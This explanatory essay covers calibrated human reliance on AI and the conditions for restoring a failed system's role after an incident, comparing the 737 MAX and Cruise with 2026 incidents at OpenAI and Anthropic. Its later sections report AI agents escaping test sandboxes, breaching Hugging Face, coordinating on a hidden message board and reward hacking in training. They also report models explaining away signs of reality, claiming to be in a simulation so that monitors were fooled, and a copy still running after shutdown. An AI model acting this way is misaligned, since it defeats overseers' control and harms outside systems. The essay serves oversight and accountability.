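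People can learn to use confidence scores, even exaggerated ones. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a cloud of moving coloured dots and an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants had only the AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right. After each of the 50 rounds, they learned whether they had judged correctly. With an overconfident AI, they were right 55 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and 87 per cent in the last ten. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62 to 19 per cent.

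An overconfident AI can therefore still be useful if it gives its wrong answers lower confidence scores than its right ones. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence signalled a likely error, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern. The experiment made learning easy, because feedback was immediate and someone who read the scores perfectly could have been right 97 per cent of the time. If an agent gives nearly every finding the same high score, operators can't learn from the scores which findings to trust.

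A fixed rule may use an AI's probabilities better than people do. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 20 people ten hard visual puzzles along with an AI's probability for each possible answer. The AI was right on six of the ten, and participants scored about the same, at 60.5 per cent. They would have scored 69.5 per cent under a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was much more probable than its second, and otherwise kept the person's. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the same answers, so the rule needs a new test.

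### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation may help someone check an AI's answer, or it may only make the answer more persuasive. Cohen and colleagues found examples of both. In one experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles by themselves, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after they saw the answer. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy was then 49 per cent.

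Explanations worked much better on logic questions from an American law school entrance test. The AI was again right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw an explanation written by a language model scored 72.5 per cent, higher than the AI alone. The group with explanations corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5 per cent for the group without. Even with explanations, people missed more than half of the errors, and each group had only 20 people.

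The difference probably arose because readers could compare a written argument with the wording of the question, but to check a description of a visual pattern they more or less had to solve the puzzle again. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) similarly argues that people check when checking takes little effort compared with what they gain. *AI Watchdog* (2026) sums up five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task.

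Short explanations that point to the evidence suit investigations because they make the AI's claims quicker to check. If the AI links each claim to the exact line of the log, and a check takes one minute instead of ten, it becomes worth checking for errors that would waste a tenth as much time. In the question-answering experiments in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12 per cent, while the AI's confidence only weakly predicted when people changed their minds.

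### Telling people about known limits

Warning people about an AI's weaknesses takes very little effort, but its effects are uneven. Ventura and colleagues told some of their participants that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's verdict on a skin lesion. The warning had a small effect on how well participants' case-by-case ratings matched the AI's performance, and this effect appeared on some measures but not others. Which 15 cases a participant saw had a far larger effect.

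Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three medical experiments in which warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's biases. In one, the researchers told participants either how accurate the AI was or how likely it was to be wrong, and stressing the risk of error worked better. A company could change its wording in this way today, since "wrong in 10 per cent of cases" and "right in 90 per cent" give the same information.

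A specific warning, such as "This agent misreads cache failures as rising demand," helps operators see which findings to doubt. A general warning is weaker because it applies equally to right and wrong answers.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer first may never form their own. Designers can prevent this with cognitive forcing, such as asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer or making them wait for it.

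*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, participants who saw only its suggestion and an explanation followed it 64 per cent of the time. Three forcing designs together reduced this to 48 per cent and raised correct answers on those questions from 8 to 27 per cent. People without AI answered 49 per cent of the same questions correctly, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

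Over all the questions, participants chose the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Since they did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, by about five percentage points. Forcing is therefore a good choice in an investigation where accepting a wrong cause does far more harm than rejecting a right one, but a poor choice where the two do equal harm.

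Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three of them failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Committing to an answer first can also make people cling to a mistake. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. If an engineer and an AI both blame the database for the same bad reason, writing her guess down first will make her more certain of it.

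### Letting people adjust the answer

The measures so far mostly address overreliance. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had also shown that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, and in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) they looked for a remedy. They again had people choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect model's, but let some of them modify the model's forecasts. Those allowed to do so were much more likely to choose the model, and they forecast better as a result. Even very small permitted adjustments were enough, which suggests that people wanted some control over the result but didn't need much.

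Letting people adjust a model's forecasts is a good remedy for disuse when the model is better than they are. But it doesn't help them notice which forecasts are wrong, and it could make them more comfortable with a bad model. It also suits numbers better than diagnoses, because an engineer can't move a root cause slightly from one server towards another the way a forecaster can move an estimate by two points. The nearest equivalent may be to let the engineer add a hypothesis that the agent must test, or reorder its list of suspects.

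### Feedback on results

To learn when to trust an AI's answers, people need to find out whether its earlier answers were correct. In most experiments on human and AI teams, participants never do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers.

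| | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The last two rows may explain why explanations looked useless on average in 2024. People who never learn the outcome cannot tell a sound explanation from one that is merely fluent. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the figure for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, its interval includes zero, and no study compared participants who got feedback with participants who did not.

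Experiments that did vary feedback fit the pattern. In one, people learned to resist a consistently wrong language model only if someone told them the right answers. But feedback alone isn't enough, since many people who see an AI's results after every round still don't change their opinion of it.

Investigators also get less feedback than participants in laboratory studies, because an outage can end without revealing whether the agent was right. To get good feedback, a company has to go back to a selection of closed cases and establish what happened.

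### Trust after an apology

After an error, a system can apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reports a test of messages of this kind in a simulated evacuation. An apology or a promise to improve could restore people's trust in a robot that had guided them badly, even though it did not make the robot a better guide. This worked when the robot gave the message as it next asked people to follow it, but not straight after the mistake.

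Messages meant to repair trust seem to become less effective after repeated errors. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert found that after a robot co-worker had failed several times, none of the repairs they tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored its perceived trustworthiness. This response is appropriate if people are weighing the robot's record against what it says.

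Whether restored trust is deserved depends on which findings the operator starts to accept again. Suppose an agent is right in 90 of every 100 findings, and after a bad error the operator accepts only 60 of the 90 right findings and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. The agent apologises, and she now accepts 84 right findings and 8 wrong ones. She handles 86 findings correctly instead of 66, but she also accepts twice as many wrong ones. If accepting a wrong finding does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one, she was better off before the apology. A survey that measured only her trust in the agent would not detect the increase in wrong findings accepted.

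An agent's explanation of its error can earn trust if it names a condition that the operator can test. If the agent says it misread the time zone on the backup servers, the operator can look for the same error in earlier cases and rerun the agent on similar logs. A promise to do better gives the operator nothing to test, and the agent will be just as prone to the error in the next investigation unless someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

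Correcting an AI's output may help more than explaining it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates both the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, and responds when the two diverge. They took its responses from research on trust repair, so it responded to excessive trust with explanations. In 15 trial sessions, corrections were observed in six cases of excessive trust, and narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six. This evidence is weak, partly because the estimate of trustworthiness used an observer's ratings. A correction could have narrowed the gap by raising that estimate without making the user more careful.

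### Checking an AI-led investigation

These results suggest a procedure for an operator who has let an AI lead. It has four steps, and their support varies.

| Step | What it can reveal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Require evidence for each claim | Claims that the records contradict | Experiments, though on quizzes and puzzles |
| Check all decisive claims and a random sample of the others by hand | False claims, and roughly how common they are | Statistical reasoning |
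| Run a second investigation, blind to the first, on a different model | Errors peculiar to one model or one line of inquiry | Reasoning, and an analogy with forensic science |
| Insert faults with known causes | Causes that the agent misses | Reasoning, and practice in other fields |

Each claim should link to the original record rather than to a passage copied into the report, because an agent can invent quotations as well as findings. The engineer should also write down her own leading hypothesis before opening the report. Experiments also support this step, though the results described above are mixed.

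The engineer needs to check every decisive claim, meaning any claim that would change the conclusion or the repair if it were false. A random sample will probably miss the one that matters. If a report makes 200 claims and a single false one leads to the wrong repair, a sample of 20 has only a one-in-ten chance of including it. Sampling is useful for estimating how often the agent's claims are false overall. If 5 per cent are false, a sample of 20 will include at least one false claim about 64 per cent of the time, and a sample of 59 will do so about 95 per cent of the time.

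The operator should also check a sample of what the agent discarded. AI agents did nearly all of the research for *AutoAnalysis*, including screening 15,495 records and rejecting about 13,100 of them on the title and abstract. If 1 per cent of the rejected papers belonged in the analysis, the agents missed about 130, nearly a third as many as the 420 they included. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they fairly call a sanity check. At that rate of error, a sample of 30 rejected papers would contain none of the missing ones 74 per cent of the time.

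They also had an agent from a different family of models review part of the work, and it largely agreed with the first. They acknowledge that this agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because different models can make similar mistakes. Suppose two agents are each wrong in 30 of 100 cases. If their errors are independent, they will both be right in 49 cases and both be wrong in nine, and might name the same wrong cause in two of those nine. They will then agree in 51 cases, and about 4 per cent of those agreements will be wrong. If the agents share weaknesses, they might both be wrong in 20 cases and name the same wrong cause in 15. They will both be right in 60, so they will agree in 75 cases, and a fifth of those agreements will be wrong.

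*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests that some of this overlap may occur even between a person and an AI, because both may rely on the same data and conventional assumptions. The operator can reduce it by having the second agent collect its own evidence without seeing the first agent's report. METR and Redwood's second agent made the account worse when it reviewed an episode that the first had already described.

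Forensic examiners have a similar safeguard called sequential unmasking, in which they record a judgement of the evidence before learning things that might bias it. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert* (2025) recommends it and argues that awareness of one's own bias is not enough to prevent it. Nobody has shown that the safeguard works for analysis agents. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) starts to test it on language models that audit software for security flaws, by having them commit to a view before they see another tool's verdict.

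The other three steps can't show how often the agents miss a cause altogether. To measure this, the operator can deliberately introduce faults into a copy of the system, or slip old incidents with established causes into an agent's queue, and count how many the agent gets wrong. Airport security services similarly test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If an agent misses six of 30 inserted faults, its miss rate on such faults is an estimated 20 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 39 per cent.

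The operator can then give the agent's reports on these faults to its usual reviewers and count how many of the agent's misses they catch before telling them which cases were planted. This gives reviewers prompt, accurate feedback, which real cases seldom provide. It may also keep them alert, since people watch a machine more closely when it fails more often. But engineers can only plant faults they have thought of, so an agent that finds all of them may still miss unexpected ones. If the agent can tell planted faults from real ones, its score may also not reflect how well it handles real ones.

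## When may a system that has failed have its role back?

An operator who withdraws an AI's lead role after a serious error must later decide whether to restore it. She can't wait for a long record without errors, because the system builds no record while it is out of use. Institutions have instead set conditions for a system's return. Regulators set these conditions in aviation and driving, but when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, the companies that made the agents set them.

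### The 737 MAX

After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the tail moved by itself. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without the new software, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over roughly 45 years, or one every three years. The FAA expected the software to arrive in time, but the Ethiopian Airlines crash came less than five months after the first.

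The grounding that followed lasted 20 months in the United States, until November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to switch off for the rest of the flight if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more. The new version pushes the nose down only once each time the angle gets too steep, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the controls.

Airlines had to install the software, separate some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before it returned to service. Pilots had to practise in a simulator, although Boeing had sold the aircraft partly on the promise that pilots of older 737s wouldn't need to.

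Regulators in Canada and the European Union examined the redesign themselves rather than simply accept the FAA's approval. The FAA had delegated much of the original certification to Boeing employees, and a panel with members from nine other aviation authorities had criticised how the agency handled MCAS. Canada and the EU approved the redesign in January 2021 and, unlike the FAA, let pilots silence a stall alarm set off by a faulty sensor. China did not approve the redesign until December 2021.

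These conditions addressed the fault that caused the crashes, but not other possible problems at Boeing. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. The repair to MCAS was still sound, but in checking it, regulators had learned very little about how Boeing assembled its aircraft.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

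The next day, Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. The DMV said that Cruise showed a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and that the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a bad internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging.

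The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The timing doesn't show which reason mattered more, because the DMV discovered the dragging and the omission together. Better evidence comes from November, when Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash. This dealt with the known fault, but Cruise did not get its permits back.

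Cruise also paid penalties to California's utilities regulator and NHTSA for the omission, and in November 2024 it admitted in a criminal case that it had given federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxis a month later, before they had resumed carrying passengers without a driver.

Regulators have good reason to treat an omission in incident reporting as a separate failure. If a company reports five serious incidents in a million miles and a regulator discovers a sixth that the company left out, the count rises by only a fifth, but the regulator no longer knows whether the true number is six or 20. A software repair doesn't resolve that doubt, because the regulator would have to judge the repair from the company's records too.

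### A restart that lasted a day

OpenAI stopped and restarted its hacking tests once before its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June 2026, a security tool detected agents scanning the company's research network, according to OpenAI's technical report. Staff traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After a software store shared by the test machines crashed, staff found on 5 July that someone had taken administrator control of it.

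They rebuilt the store, blocked the flaw the agents had used and removed a shared password. The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt store, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

The repair closed one way out but did not change what had led the agents to look for one. OpenAI later found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. During training, agents had also earned rewards for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. In early July, the managers responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered.

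The FAA made a similar mistake after the Lion Air crash, when it let the 737 MAX keep flying and relied on advice to pilots instead of a repair. In both cases, people only partly understood the failure and assumed that their measures would be enough until they knew more.

### What OpenAI paused and restarted

OpenAI was much more cautious after it discovered the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. It blocked the hacking test and stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of internal models behind most of the attack. Six days later they found another version still running. An operator who orders an AI to stop also needs a way to confirm that every copy has stopped.

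OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause for the latest models intended for release and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run.

OpenAI had another reason besides the intrusion. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

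Before work could resume, OpenAI required stronger isolation for any code that a model had written, and network controls that would hold even if an agent defeated one of them. It also required automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning and actions whenever they used tools in training or tests. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

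OpenAI resumed its workloads one at a time. It restarted the large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It planned to release Astra soon, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI did not bring back the internal model behind most of the attack. It had stopped all training and use of that model on 25 July and locked its files away.

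OpenAI's best evidence for Astra's good behaviour was a test built from the hardest hacking tasks, with tempting targets placed nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not say how many tests it ran. If it ran 100, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence bound given by the rule of three. The tests were also simulations, and Astra may have recognised them as such.

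OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This shows that the monitoring can catch the failure it was designed for, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch failures nobody has seen yet.

### What Anthropic paused and restarted

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In July, it disclosed that Claude models had entered real computer systems during hacking tests run by an outside company. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident in August.

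Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, its own hacking tests briefly, and higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. While its own tests were stopped, it built a program that blocks an attempt to escape, ends the test and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation.

Outside testers had to agree to new rules before they could resume. Before each test, they must confirm that the environment is sealed, check that the task has a solution, and tell the model what it may and may not touch. They must also watch the model while it works. They should first ask it to try to escape, under close supervision. By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the reinforcement learning were running again. Some high-risk training remained paused until people could review it or Anthropic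 had improved its monitoring program.

The public learned about the training pause only when most of it was over, so outsiders could not have examined the conditions for restarting before then. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said on 14 August that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. That statement concerned whole models, so it did not contradict a pause in some of their training.

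An earlier pause at Anthropic shows that a sound procedure can still let faults through. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because many rewarded cheating or didn't work properly. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks and let each one back only after someone had repaired and recertified it. Even so, Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

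Anthropic also restarted before it fully understood the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In a later assessment, it withdrew this explanation and concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no single root cause in their training.

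The same assessment tested newer models in a copy of the worst incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. They always said first that they thought the environment was simulated, which it was, so the real-world rate could be much lower. But 30 per cent is too high to treat the fault as fixed.

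Anthropic therefore depends heavily on monitoring and isolation. Its live monitors caught these behaviours reliably, but the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, and they treated the claim as true.

### The case for outside investigators

METR argues that AI companies should log every incident in which an agent acts against its users' intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 such incidents across four companies in a May 2026 report.

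An investigation of this kind would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the causes in training and assess whether the company's planned fixes address those causes.

METR says investigators need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour. They also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, the company would train versions of a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This could take weeks or months.

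METR and Redwood's own inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this standard. The investigators had only six days and no access to the main model, and they had to keep to the period OpenAI had chosen, 7 to 13 July. As Wijk and colleagues explain, the inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

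The choice of dates mattered because OpenAI traced much of the agents' behaviour to training before July. Agents had first left messages for one another in May. The outside investigators could describe what the agents did during the attack, but they could not check OpenAI's account of why the agents had learned to do it or say whether the repairs would work.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. They state that, except where they say so, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring because they had seen the material, but readers have to take their word for it. They took no payment and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI could have refused them access, and any AI company can refuse future investigators.

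Anthropic offered METR better terms. Anthropic says METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two can extend it.

METR's involvement helped before its analysis began. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Having to assemble evidence for an outside inquiry can therefore improve a company's own investigation.

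### How air-accident investigators differ

Air-accident investigators can act without an invitation. ICAO's rules require countries to investigate serious accidents and to give investigators independence and unrestricted access to the evidence. In the United States, the NTSB can demand documents and testimony, and it has been separate from the department that contains the FAA since 1975. It can therefore criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer, as it did over the assumptions behind MCAS.

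The NTSB still needs the manufacturer's help, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. Boeing's engineers can join an investigation to supply facts, but they don't take part in the NTSB's analysis or decide the probable cause. After Boeing discussed the panel blowout investigation with reporters in 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation. When OpenAI was under investigation, by contrast, it controlled the investigators' access.

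The NTSB makes recommendations, but the FAA decides how to respond to them and whether to ground an aircraft or approve its return. NTSB investigators therefore have no earlier approval of their own to defend. They investigate to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and American law bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

AI companies currently face a different kind of compulsory inquiry. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A subpoena can obtain documents that a voluntary inquiry cannot. But a prosecutor mainly wants to know if someone broke the law, and a company that fears a penalty has reason to say as little as possible about the cause.

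Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private. A full account of an attack can teach others how to repeat it, so OpenAI reported the software flaws to the supplier before publishing details. Transcripts may contain stolen passwords or other people's data. Records of how a company trains its models could help competitors, and a model that is good at hacking would be dangerous if someone stole a copy.

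These reasons justify limiting what investigators publish, but they are much weaker reasons for limiting what investigators see. The NTSB handles trade secrets, and American law forbids it from releasing cockpit voice recordings, although it can publish relevant parts of the transcript. AI investigators could similarly work inside a company's secure systems and publish their findings without the dangerous details. Someone other than the company would need to settle disputes over what to remove.

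### Conditions for a return

The table compares the decisions about the 737 MAX and the two AI companies on six conditions. Cruise is not included because it never got its driverless role back.

| Condition | 737 MAX | OpenAI, by 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, by 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause established | Yes | Partly: traced to training, but only by OpenAI | Partly: no single root cause found |
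| Repair verified | Yes, by regulators | Partly, in the company's own tests | Partly, in the company's own tests |
| Outside check before return | Yes, by several authorities | Of the agents' behaviour, not the repair | No: METR's inquiry was still being planned |
| Limited return | Yes, aircraft by aircraft | Yes, workload by workload | Yes, with some training still paused |
| Monitoring | Yes, including satellite tracking by the FAA | Yes | Yes |
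| Stated trigger for withdrawal | No fixed one, but regulators can ground it | Yes, for a flagged run | Yes, for a flagged run |

The AI companies did best on the conditions they could meet alone. Internal committees at OpenAI reviewed its investigation and repairs, and one of them belongs to the board of the foundation that oversees the company. Such a review is better than leaving the decision to the team that wants to restart, but the committee is still part of the organisation that benefits from restarting.

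A company could make an outside check easier by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. Industries with dangerous equipment have long used safety cases. With a safety case, an outsider can ask whether the evidence supports each step of the argument that the new safeguards are enough, whereas a list of the safeguards would only let her confirm that they exist.

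Giving a system back only part of its workload reduces the harm from a fault that everyone missed. Suppose a restored agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, and staff need a day to notice and stop it. At 100,000 runs a day, it will do so about ten times before they stop it. At 10,000 runs a day, it will do so about once, and the company will still learn about the fault.

The triggers in the table specify when staff should stop a particular run, but not when a model should lose its role after a series of smaller failures. The companies still rely largely on judgement to decide that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", Axios reports. People who want a project to continue may be slow to reach that conclusion.

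An operator can set a firmer rule for withdrawing the lead role from an analysis agent if she chooses it before the agent returns. For example, she might withdraw the role again if the agent makes two or more serious errors in its next 50 checked cases. This rule would remove an agent with a true error rate of 10 per cent about 97 per cent of the time, and would wrongly remove one with a rate of 1 per cent about 9 per cent of the time. She can adjust the numbers to suit the harm an error would do, but she should do so before she sees the results.
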